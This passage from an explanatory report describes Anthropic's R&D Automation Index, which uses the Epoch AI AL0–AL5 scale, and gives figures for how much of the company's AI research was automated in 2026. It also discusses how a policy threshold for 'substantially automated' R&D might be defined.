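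Anthropic published a first version of one measure, its R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic classified its work using Slack messages and other internal records. It put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

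Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly and wants other laboratories to do the same. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, so outsiders may be able to check some of this.

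A usable trigger would have to specify the level of automation as well as the percentage, and who does the rating. If "substantially automated" means AL4, the index put Anthropic about halfway to the 50% threshold in August, and a straight line through the company's two readings would reach the threshold in February 2027. If AL3 also counts, Anthropic had already passed it.
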